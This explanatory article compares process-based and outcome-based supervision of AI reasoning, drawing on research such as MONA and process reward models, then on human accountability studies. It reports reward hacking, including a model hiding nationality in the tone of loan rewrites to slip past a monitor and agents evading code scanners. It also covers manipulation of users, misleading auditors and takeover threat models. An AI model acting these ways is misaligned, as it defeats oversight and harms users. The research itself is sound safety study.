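# Process-based and outcome-based supervision of AI reasoning

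## Rewarding the steps or rewarding the result

Process-based supervision gives an AI system feedback on each step of its work, judged on its own merits, while outcome-based supervision gives feedback only on the final result. A teacher supervises the process by marking every line of a pupil's working, and the outcome by checking only the last line against an answer key. The distinction applies to any sequence of actions, but most of the research concerns the working that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write out on the way to an answer.

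### How a model learns from a score

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far; a program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the prompt asks for working, or earlier training has led the model to show it, the text includes intermediate steps before the answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. Each step can use the results of earlier ones, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) cites half a dozen studies in which writing out steps improved performance on reasoning tasks. The paper's own experiments, at DeepMind, used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each line of the trace counted as a step, and the last line gave the answer. In reinforcement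 learning (training by trial and reward), the model is then called a policy, meaning a rule that takes the problem and the steps so far and chooses the next step.

Reinforcement learning repeats a short loop. The policy generates several attempts at a problem, a program or a person or another model scores them, and an update to the policy's internal weights makes the high-scoring attempts more probable next time. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the numbers for one large run, which produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each round took 32 questions and 16 attempts at each. A program did the scoring. For mathematics it compared the answer, which the model had to write in a fixed place, with the known answer; for code it ran the attempt against test cases. A reward that a program computes in this way is a verifiable reward. A second reward, for putting the reasoning between the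 right markers, carried equal weight. The next stage compared the attempts at one question with each other. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, its standing in the group of 16 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Ignoring the reward for markers, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update, which DeepSeek ran for 10,400 rounds, raises the probability of the text in the right attempts and lowers the probability of the text in the wrong ones. To keep the model from changing too much, the method limits what the update can gain by changing an attempt's probability and penalizes drift from a reference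 copy of the model. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the answer check on that question in that round.

The score can also come from a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a reasoning trace. The two are trained on different labels, but their outputs can look the same. Uesato and colleagues built one of each, and both models output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. For the ORM, all the steps of a solution had the same training label, which depended on whether the final answer matched the reference. For the PRM, human annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning false information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct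 solution. Steps before that mistake were labelled correct, and everything from it onwards was labelled incorrect.

The loop depends on the scorer. In their most outcome-based version, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 full solutions to a problem, discarded those with a wrong final answer and trained the model to imitate the rest. In the process-based version, they built a solution line by line. The policy generated 96 candidates for the next step, they kept the one the PRM scored highest, and the policy continued from there until it gave an answer or reached 15 steps. They then trained the model on the finished solution.

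### A right answer from wrong steps

Each kind of supervision has a corresponding error rate. Final-answer error is the share of problems whose final answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 problems wrong, its final-answer error is 20%, and if 80 of the 800 remaining solutions contain a wrong step, its trace error is 10%. Trace error leaves out wrong answers because anyone with an answer key can easily filter them out. Wrong steps behind a right answer are harder to catch, and Uesato and colleagues needed human raters to go through 200 right-answer solutions from each model.

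They print one such solution, chosen for being bad, from a model trained on final answers alone. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model's first step correctly multiplies three outings by two masks to get 6 masks a day. The second step makes no sense. The model writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct final answer.

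A final-answer check gives this solution full marks. The update then makes the whole text more probable, including the error about days within a day, just as it would for a flawless solution. An ORM in training would also receive the solution with every step labeled "correct", because the final answer is right. The human labels for the three steps are correct, incorrect and incorrect. The line with the right number is still labeled incorrect because the label records whether all the steps so far are correct. In the line-by-line version of the loop, the second step would have had to outscore 95 other candidates, which should not happen with a decent PRM.

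The arithmetic may have been sound and only the English in the trace wrong. Training on final answers does not penalize errors in the English as long as the final number is correct.

### Between the two ends

Much of what people build falls between pure process and pure outcome. In an April 2022 post for Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit, Stuhlmüller and Byun described a spectrum of systems. At the process end, people can understand how the system divides up its task, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly. At the outcome end, training tunes the whole system together for the final result. Their example of trust in process was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts, without having seen similar telescopes succeed.

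An outcome-based search engine, for example, is a neural network trained to retrieve documents that users rate highly. To build a process-based one, the designers first write down how an ideal judge would assess a search result. They break "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field or how other pages link to the result, and train a separate network to answer each. In an intermediate design, they keep the smaller questions but use user ratings to set how much weight each answer gets.

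The other example is an adviser on business decisions such as trades, hiring and product launches. The outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so it learns what looks good in hindsight. The process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, after a thorough evaluation aided by AI tools. An intermediate version imitates decisions that people chose in advance, but when several options look about equally good, it picks the one with the best predicted long-term numbers.

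### What gets the score, and what the score rests on

The two examples are process-based for somewhat different reasons. The search engine example is mostly process-based because someone has divided the job into parts and supervises each one. The adviser example is process-based because the supervisor judges a decision before its consequences are known. Discussions of process supervision often treat these as the same distinction, but they are separate. The first is whether each step or the whole attempt gets a score. The second is whether the score is based on a judgement of the work itself, which someone could make before seeing the outcome, or on how things turned out. Four common sources of reward differ in how they combine these.

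| Source of the score | What gets a score | What the score rests on | The face-mask solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | Each step | Judgement of the step | First step passes, the rest fail |
| Step labels estimated from rollouts | Each step | How sampled continuations turn out | Probably every step passes |
| Check of the final answer | The whole attempt | How the attempt turned out | Passes |
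| A human's overall rating | The whole attempt | Usually a judgement of the whole | Depends on whether the rater reads the working |

The rollout row causes the most confusion. A rollout is a continuation sampled from a given point to see how it ends. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model finish a solution eight times from a given step and labelled the step good if any of the eight reached the known answer. A variant scores the step by the fraction that did. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so each step gets its own score without anyone judging the step itself. In the face-mask solution, the number 12 already appears by the end of the second step. Most continuations would presumably repeat it, so the nonsensical reasoning would be labelled good.

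Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish a PRM, which is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of eventual success. Labels from rollouts introduce that estimate into the PRM's training. Usage in the field is looser. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, treat both human and automatic labels as process supervision. On the definition at the head of this section, rollout labels are only half process-based, because they give feedback on each step but base it on the chance of eventual success rather than on the step itself.

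The term "process reward model" (PRM) describes the form of a model's output, not the source of its training signal. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution, but rewards it only when the overall verdict is right, so the model learns to score steps from outcomes.

A human's overall rating is also hard to classify. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines process supervision as a reward at every step and outcome supervision as only the total reward for the complete run. It therefore treats people's preferences between whole responses as an extension of outcome supervision. That is right about what gets scored, but the rating may not be based on real-world results. Someone who rates an AI's business plan usually has to judge it before knowing how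 it will turn out. If she rates the AI after following its advice for a year, her rating is based on what happened.

The choice of how to judge solutions can matter even when every label covers a whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on whole-solution labels from two sources, a check of the final answer and the assessment of a large process reward model. The process reward model's labels were noticeably more effective. One weakness of the answer check is that it passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

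What a score rests on is also a matter of degree. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the name of a training method from Google DeepMind, list six ways for an overseer to approve an action, roughly from the least to the most dependent on outcomes:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves the action if it would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be, given that the AI will carry on.
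3. The overseer leaves that prediction to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward that results.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The AI finishes it in the real world, and the overseer passes on the reward that ordinary reinforcement learning would have used.

MONA requires approval that does not depend on an action's observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues say this rules out several automatic methods of labeling steps, including *Math-Shepherd*'s rollouts.

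Human step labels are not purely process-based either. DeepMind's annotators could see the reference solution and the model's finished attempt. Uesato and colleagues also warn that a person who rates intermediate steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to some evaluation of where they led, and it would be hard to tell which from the labels alone. Even with a score on every step, a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can still learn an early move because of what it makes possible later, since each step earns credit for the rewards that follow it. DeepMind's line-by-line loop avoided this by treating each step as a separate episode.

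A written trace does not by itself make training process-based. All the methods that Uesato and colleagues compared produced traces, including the one supervised only on final answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning per question, but its reward depended only on the answer and the markers around the reasoning. A trace does make process-based supervision possible, because it gives people steps in ordinary language to assess.

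In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay with updates from 2025, Steven Byrnes argues that each printed step is itself the outcome of hidden computation, so calling the arrangement process-based at first seemed to him "almost a shell game". After a long exchange with one of its advocates, he settled on a different reading, which depends on judging steps before they are carried out. The AI proposes a step, an auditor sometimes assesses it before anyone acts on it, and the training signal reaches only the thinking done since the previous step. Supervision can then count as process-based even if five hours of unreadable brainstorming precede a step, provided the AI had no contact with the outside world during that time. Byrnes thinks that Stuhlmüller and Byun mean something else, centred on limiting hidden computation.

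The choice matters for safety because a system rewarded for results can learn to do whatever produces a highly rated result, including manipulating people or corrupting the measurement without anyone noticing. Uesato and colleagues argue that feedback on individual actions removes this incentive, because the reward for an action doesn't depend on its later effects on people or on the measurement.

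## Why rewarding steps might be safer, and the objections

The safety case for supervising steps combines four claims. First, AI systems can game measures of results. Second, if someone judges each step before its results are known, a system earns nothing by corrupting the measure later. Third, selecting steps that people understand produces systems that people understand. Fourth, supervising steps works on tasks whose results arrive late or never. A person could accept any one of these claims without the rest, and the objections are much stronger against some than others.

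### Gaming the measure

Nobody knows how to specify a long-term objective such as having no side effects that people would object to if they understood them, so developers train on a proxy that mostly measures whether things look good. Stuhlmüller and Byun, in their post for Ought, expect the gap between the proxy and the real objective to matter more as systems improve. They expect more and more effort to go into raising scores on the proxy, and if compromising sensors or corrupting institutions is easier than doing the job, they expect some system to eventually do that instead. The worst case they consider is an AI takeover.

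Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers wanted, and how worrying it is depends on the reward. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a move that wins is a good move even if it baffles people. Few tasks outside games have such a complete measure of success. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. They mention chip layout, where outcome feedback can use measures such as power consumption and chip area, while judging individual design steps would require detailed expert knowledge.

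Developers can also fix the measure when they catch a system gaming it, but this doesn't address gaming they fail to detect. Uesato and colleagues ask, for example, how anyone would determine whether a system had influenced its users' preferences. Fixes can also backfire. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money through a computer by emailing people ransomware, which a scanner on outgoing code catches. If the developers then use the scanner as a training signal, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, leaving them worse off than before.

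There is good reason to distrust measures of results, but a person's judgement of steps is also a measure, and may be just as easy to fool. Distrust of measures therefore doesn't favour either kind of supervision on its own.

### An assistant that changes its user's tastes

The tampering argument is supposed to favour process-based supervision when the two methods are otherwise evenly matched. Uesato and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that deals with the same user repeatedly and learns from her total satisfaction across those interactions. The assistant could raise its score by steering her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

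To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the assistant suggests a film every week for ten weeks, and the user rates each one out of 10. Her tastes are broad and hard to predict. In week 1 the assistant can suggest a film that suits her current tastes, or push the first film in a long superhero series. She likes the superhero film a bit less, but it gets her into the series, and after that she is easy to please.

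| Suggestion in week 1 | Rating in week 1 | Rating in each later week | Total over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film that suits her | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| The superhero film | 6 | 9 | 87 |

With outcome-based supervision, the assistant's reward is the total of her ratings, so suggesting the superhero film in week 1 brings 87 points rather than 70. The update makes every choice in the 87-point run more probable, including that first one. This can train the assistant to narrow her tastes even though nobody asked for that, and the assistant need not represent the idea at all. With process-based supervision, the week 1 suggestion is rewarded only for its own rating, so the superhero film gets 6 points and the alternative gets 7. The later 9s reward only the later suggestions, which are good ones given how her tastes have changed by then.

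Uesato and colleagues claim only that process-based feedback removes the assistant's reward for changing her tastes, not that it prevents the change. If both films earned a 7 in week 1, training would favour neither. If the superhero film earned an 8, training would favour it for its immediate appeal, even though it would also change her tastes.

The incentive disappears only if training does not credit week 1 with the ratings from later weeks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same ten ratings would still credit it with the later 9s, even though each week gets its own rating. Farquhar and colleagues make this complaint about step rewards as people commonly use them. They argue that combining step rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model to follow a process that looks good and also gets a high score at the end, which can make a bad process harder to detect.

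If credit never passes back to earlier steps, an assistant trained only on the current week's rating would never learn to ask a tedious question about the user's tastes now in order to do better next month. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is meant to preserve that kind of foresight. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's advance estimate of how much it will help later, and no reward flows back from later steps. In one test, a Gemini model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewrite alone, while a second model penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality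 through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, with identical rewards, it reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality in the application did not affect its performance. In a coding task, MONA similarly earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on tests that the model had never seen. The researchers designed these tasks to encourage cheating, and each was only two steps long, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter.

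### When the step labels come from outcomes

The tampering argument holds only if the labels for each step don't already reflect later outcomes. Suppose the assistant's developers have no one to judge the suggestion in week 1, so they estimate its quality from rollouts. They run the remaining nine weeks several times, with the user or a good simulation of her, and label the suggestion with the average total. The superhero film gets a label of about 87 and the other film gets about 70. Even if the developers then train on each step separately and pass no credit back from later steps, the assistant will still learn to push the superhero film.

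Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on the loan task. They replaced the overseer's approval of the rewrite with a rollout, in which a frozen copy of a model read the rewrite and made the decision, and they used the quality of that decision as the approval. The hacking returned, because although the model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, it learned to encode nationality in the sentiment of the rewrite, and the frozen model detected it.

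Process-based supervision can lose its protection if the overseer relies on forecasts of the outcome. If the overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan decision will turn out, traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. To keep the protection, the overseer has to ask whether the step is a good idea rather than whether it will score well.

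Rollout labels can still be useful in mathematics. No step in a solution can alter the answer key, so the labels can reward bad reasoning but not tampering with the key. For the same reason, mathematics is a poor place to test the tampering argument. Uesato and colleagues point out that wrong steps usually make a solution less likely to reach the right answer, whereas manipulating people may well raise the satisfaction they report. Training on outcomes probably encourages a sound process more in mathematics than in most other domains.

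### Steps that people understand

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that process supervision is more likely to produce reasoning humans can interpret, because it rewards the model for following reasoning they endorse. It adds that outcome supervision may reward a process nobody would approve of and is generally harder to scrutinize. The post also claims a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performed better, though only in mathematics. The experiment used reward models to choose among solutions and counted how often the chosen solution had the right final answer, so it did not test whether process supervision is safer.

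The argument is plausible for the written steps. If human judges reject steps they can't follow, training will select for steps they can follow. Training on results doesn't select for this, and may settle on strategies that are hard to understand if those are the easiest way to a good score. Uesato and colleagues found a hint of this when they further trained a model on final answers after training it on human solutions. It got more answers right and made slightly more mistakes in the traces behind them, but the increase in mistakes was within the noise.

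Overseers can understand the written steps without understanding the system, because most of the computation happens inside the network and the steps need not reflect it. Stuhlmüller and Byun want limits on this hidden computation as well as readable steps, to reduce the information available to a model but not to its overseers. They also accept that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets the weights in every layer to whatever makes the whole network work. Designers can shrink the opaque parts by splitting the task into smaller pieces, but the computation within each piece stays opaque. A system with thousands of small, comprehensible parts can also still surprise the people who built it.

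### Results that come late or never

The remaining argument for rewarding steps concerns which tasks AI will be good at. Outcome data are easy to get for keeping people engaged with videos, persuading someone in a short conversation or predicting what will happen in 30 minutes. They are difficult or impossible to get for 30-year forecasts, government policy and much theoretical research. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that if the field can train only on outcomes, it will produce AI that is very good at the first group of tasks and not much help with the second.

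Their remedy is to break a long task into short ones that make sense separately. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could:

- clarify the question,
- search for candidate papers,
- check whether each study asks a similar question about similar people,
- check whether it is a randomized trial and how likely it is to be biased,
- discard the studies that fail and summarize the rest, or relax the question and start again if none survive.

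People can demonstrate and assess each of these in one sitting. Waiting to see whether the supplements worked would take much longer, and one person's health is weak evidence.

This is probably the easiest of the four claims to defend, because it doesn't depend on predicting how a future AI might misbehave. It assumes that the task can be divided into steps and that someone knows a good way to do it. If the procedure is bad, step labels will teach a model to follow it very well, and if the outcome never becomes known, nothing will reveal the mistake. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe their own procedure for iron supplements as far from great.

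### Judges can approve only what they understand

Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that an AI supervised in this way might be unable to do anything significant. He imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The idea may be excellent, but the auditor hasn't spent months on the project and has no way to know. Because the AI has no stake in the airplane and is only trying to pass the audit, she would have to do more than confirm that the proposal is sensible. She would have to pick it out of a thousand or a million similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward. At the extreme, she would have to redo the project herself.

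A related complaint is that step judges rule out good actions when people can't follow the reasons for them. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would find it difficult or impossible to produce such a move, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

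They have several replies. Evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with it, so an AI can outperform its judge. Approval can also be slow and expensive, since it happens during training, and a developer could commission a whole research project to assess one proposal. There is a theorem as well. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that some expert would go on to collect from the situation the action leads to. Write $V_{\text{expert}}(s')$ for that future reward, where $s'$ is the next situation. The trained policy then chooses

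$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + V_{\text{expert}}(s') \,\right]$$

At every point the policy takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own action is always among the options, so the policy does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, and it can do better. This shows that approval doesn't limit an AI to imitation. It is a weak answer to Byrnes's objection, though, because it assumes the judge knows exactly where each action would lead, and his auditor doesn't.

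It therefore matters how MONA performs with an imperfect judge, but there is little evidence. Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA in a small gridworld, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera with a box and pushing in two. When they added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent could still do the task without cheating, provided they let it optimize over more steps ahead. In an independent preprint, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval in this gridworld with learned classifiers. In the original released data, ordinary reinforcement learning had cheated 91.5% of the time and MONA with exact approval had never cheated. Heath's best learned judge also produced no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. However, Heath's agent trained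 for about 1,500 steps, while the original trained for about a million. Heath attributes the failure to too little optimization, but we can't tell from this result whether the short training run or a bad judge was responsible.

Byrnes was thinking of future systems that plan and learn somewhat as human brains do. He said his objection might not apply to language models, and that rewarding steps might not make the AI of the time less capable, and might even make it more capable. The losses and gains measured in mathematics come from problems where a competent person can follow every step, so they don't settle whether his objection is right.

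### Harmless steps that add up

A judge who looks at one step at a time may approve every step on the way to a bad result. Uesato and colleagues note that harmless-looking decisions can add up to large effects. They raise this as an objection to patching outcome measures, but it applies equally to judging individual steps.

Farquhar and colleagues focus on what training rewards. They call a hack "multi-step" if at least two of its steps were jointly necessary for the high score and none was enough alone. If no credit passes from later steps to earlier ones, the step that sets up the hack earns nothing for what a later step makes of it, so training doesn't encourage the combination. This works even if the judge doesn't recognize the pattern, which is an advantage over monitoring, where somebody has to.

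The protection has gaps. A step that sets up a hack may look good for other reasons, and if it does, the model learns it anyway and can exploit it later. Farquhar and colleagues say they therefore cannot prove that short-sighted training rules out any class of hacks, although they think stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than optimizing for one. Another gap is slow drift, which can happen without any step that sets up a hack. Suppose each film suggestion is slightly narrower than the last, and the user, whose tastes have shifted a little since the previous week, rates every one an 8. Each suggestion deserves its reward at the time, but after a year she watches only superhero films.

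A judge who sees the whole history could catch the drift by comparing the user's current tastes with their original ones. Having the judge assess a larger step, such as a month of suggestions, would also help, but a larger step gives a model more room to do harm within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while staying safely below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. They admit that for a very capable system, the right step size may be small and hard to determine.

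### Fooling the judge

Training on approval teaches a model to get approval. Farquhar and colleagues analyse the incentives with a diagram of what each action can influence and what the training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model an incentive to use each action to influence every later situation and reward. MONA limits that incentive to the immediate situation and the rewards for that action. Those rewards include the judge's approval, so the model can still gain by misleading the judge about the current step. MONA therefore doesn't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear in a single reply, or a coding model from writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs.

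Byrnes gives the example of an AI working on laser sensors for cars. It reports that it is unsure about the safety rules and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The AI may already know the rules, but the auditor can't tell, so the report that scores best may be false. Byrnes expects training to make the explanations attached to proposals more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check them.

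Holden Karnofsky, whose version of process-based supervision Byrnes was examining, replies that making proposals look better than they are is not the sort of habit that leads to AI escaping human control. Byrnes tentatively accepts this. The model has learned to pass an audit, which is bad, but training has never rewarded it for acquiring money or influence in the outside world.

The objection came up again when Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA online. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, thought an agent could often recover from a weak judge's errors. If the agent should be booking a table on a restaurant's website and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the next approved action can be to go back. He would even let the overseer see the immediate effect of each click, which slightly relaxes the rule about consequences to avoid silly mistakes. Another participant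 argued that it is easier to fool someone about the result of several weeks' work than about a single step. That seems right when a human judges the result, but less so when a program checks it thoroughly, because there is no person to fool. Uesato and colleagues would use outcomes in that situation anyway.

### Goals that no step label touches

The arguments so far concern what training rewards, which Byrnes separates from a harder problem. In the easier problem, an AI seeks a little power during training, nobody notices, it scores better, and the habit grows. He agrees that judging steps before they happen solves this. In the harder one, the AI never seeks power during training but later does so without warning, because it has acquired a goal its overseers never intended.

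Step labels might produce such a goal by accident. To predict what an auditor will approve, an AI must form expectations about the future, because the auditor's opinion depends on what she thinks will happen. Those expectations will correlate with the reward, so the AI could come to want certain futures for their own sake. Byrnes grants that training would discourage such a want if it led the AI to sacrifice its current score for later events. But he says this doesn't happen under normal conditions, because an AI that wants the project to go well would choose the same step as one that wants to pass the audit. Their choices would differ only in unfamiliar situations, and a capable AI might act successfully in one of those before anyone corrects it. This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that the model learned an aim that matched the reward in training but doesn't match it elsewhere.

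Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely under process-based supervision than the problems caused by rewarding unintended outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that MONA prevents it. They say MONA removes an incentive, but a model whose character came from elsewhere in its training might still pursue hacks that MONA doesn't encourage.

The disagreement is partly about how much thinking the AI does between steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect fewer hidden goals if each component has little computation and memory to hide them in. Byrnes agrees that tiny steps would reassure him, but he doubts that an AI limited to them could figure out anything useful. If each step allows hours of unreadable brainstorming, he expects the AI to be useful, but also to have practised planning, inventing strategies and modelling its auditor. He hopes instead to shape a system's motivations directly,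 and he doesn't think step labels make that any easier.

### Two habits that are hard to break

Even if supervising steps is safer, developers might not do it. Stuhlmüller and Byun partly concede this. If a system is made of sensible parts, training all the parts together for a single metric can almost always improve its performance on that metric. The parts then drift from their original roles, and soon nobody can interpret them separately. Image recognition and language processing both moved from structured systems to networks trained end to end, which performed much better.

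They call outcome-based optimization an attractor, a state that a field slides into and has trouble leaving. They suggest that process-based optimization could be one too, because a process-based system could resist changes that undermine it. Any proposed change would come with reasons, which another part of the system would review. If somebody proposed adjusting some weights merely because the results improved, the reviewer would reject the change because it blurred a component's role. They acknowledge that this pull is narrower than the pull of outcomes, since it works only within a single system and requires a fairly clear distinction between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't.

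A commenter on the post asked why anyone running such a system would install that reviewer, when they would be under strong pressure to optimize for the outcome. The commenter suggested that modular systems might be cheaper. A company building a robot arm could buy a general vision network and a general movement network that many customers had already paid for, instead of training one network for everything. That would favour separate parts, although each part might still have learned from outcomes.

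Stuhlmüller and Byun also hoped that laws on algorithmic transparency would favour processes that people can inspect, and that trouble with early advanced systems would persuade people to switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, provided the know-how existed by then. They thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with a small amount of training on outcomes, by the time AI transformed the economy. OpenAI hoped in 2023 that people would adopt process supervision because it performed better, which would make a law unnecessary.

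MONA gives up some measured reward almost by definition, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes exactly what the developers measure. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of January 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead, because they thought people could still detect and patch most reward hacking. A company that follows this advice trains on outcomes until the hacking becomes too subtle to catch, and switches to MONA only after building all its tools and experience around outcome-based training.

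## People held to account for process or for outcome

Psychologists and management researchers have studied a similar choice about how to hold people accountable. People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached a decision, while people under outcome accountability answer for how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review arguments about which is better in schools, auditing, sales, health care and intelligence analysis. Supporters of process accountability say it is unfair and inefficient to judge people on results they can't control. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people who answer only for following procedure will follow it whether or not it works, and will have an excuse when it fails. Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability, but later work has made that conclusion much less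 certain.

### A good bet that loses

Suppose a manager can spend $100,000 on a project that has a 60% chance of bringing in $300,000 and otherwise brings in nothing. The expected return is 0.6 × $300,000 = $180,000, an average gain of $80,000, so a company that can afford the loss should want her to take this bet every time. But if ten managers each take such a bet, about four will lose the $100,000, and a boss who looks only at results will conclude that those four decided badly. The boss may also promote a colleague who paid $100,000 for a 10% chance of $500,000 and got lucky, although that bet loses $50,000 on average.

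In 1988, Baron and Hershey described outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision, based on the same information, as worse when it turns out badly. The bias affects the person judging, so it can also distort process accountability if a reviewer knows the result when she asks for the reasons.

A boss could judge the manager fairly well on 20 results, but hardly at all on one. If she takes 20 independent bets like the first one, she loses money overall only if six or fewer pay off, which has a probability of about 0.7%.

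### Throwing good money after bad

People who answer for results may also find it hard to abandon a failing project. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways to reduce this tendency, known as escalating commitment (described in Pala, Vriens and Vennix, *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*). Participants invested in a course of action, learned that it was going badly and then decided how much more to put in. One group expected to be evaluated on their decision process, and another on how effective their initial investment had been. Process accountability reduced later investment, while outcome accountability increased commitment.

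Having people set minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed also worked, and so did reducing their worries about justifying themselves. Asking people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not seem to help. Simonson and Staw's results fit an explanation based on self-justification, in which someone who must answer for the first investment needs it to succeed, and pulling out would mean admitting that it won't.

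The accountability result has not replicated well. A later team followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible and found no effect of either kind of accountability. Their second experiment used a stronger manipulation and a larger sample, and also found no effect.

Even the tendency to escalate commitment is in some doubt. Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), which started this research, found that people committed more to a failing course of action when they were personally responsible for it. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no evidence of this among 365 participants, who invested more in more promising projects. FORRT's record for Staw's paper lists one other replication, with mixed results. In Pala and colleagues' experiment, 38 students who received no decision aid cut their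 average investment in a supermarket strategy from about €774,000 to €624,000 after bad news, though this may still have been too much.

An earlier study reported that accountability reduced loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible, but found no effect of either in two experiments.

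### When explaining the method helps

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability in two experiments on judgement in 1996. Process accountability did not make people's judgements more accurate overall. In the first experiment it improved calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. In the second it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. People who had to justify their process also used irrelevant information more often, perhaps because it made their explanations fuller.

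Holding people to account for outcomes can make them abandon a good rule. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked participants to guess whether students had graduated with honours, using each student's grades in three randomly selected courses. The researchers told them that guessing "honours" for two or three As, and "not honours" otherwise, would be right 70% of the time. Participants whose evaluation and rewards depended on accuracy were more likely to depart from the rule, and they did worse than the control group. The rule still fails on three guesses in ten, and someone who answers for every failure will presumably be tempted to look for a better one, even when none is available.

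Three experiments by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, reported in full in De Langhe's *Contingencies* (2011), provide the clearest test of when process accountability helps. In the first, 131 undergraduates predicted the popularity of mobile phones for elderly people on a scale from 0 to 8. The eight phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons, and each appeared 15 times. After each prediction, participants saw the phone's actual popularity. The process group expected to be interviewed about their strategy and scored on how well they justified it, while the outcome group expected to be scored only on accuracy.

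Half the participants had a task in which each feature added a fixed amount to popularity, apart from some random noise. If $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are 1 when a phone has the more popular version of each feature and 0 otherwise, then

$$P_{\text{simple}} = 1 + 3C_1 + 2C_2 + C_3$$

For the other half, the researchers transformed those scores so that no feature was good or bad on its own:

$$P_{\text{complex}} = 7 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,(P_{\text{simple}} - 4)^2$$

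Four of the eight phones show the difference. The numbers leave out the noise.

| Features present | Popularity in the simple task | Popularity in the complex task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| $C_1$ only | 4 | 7 |
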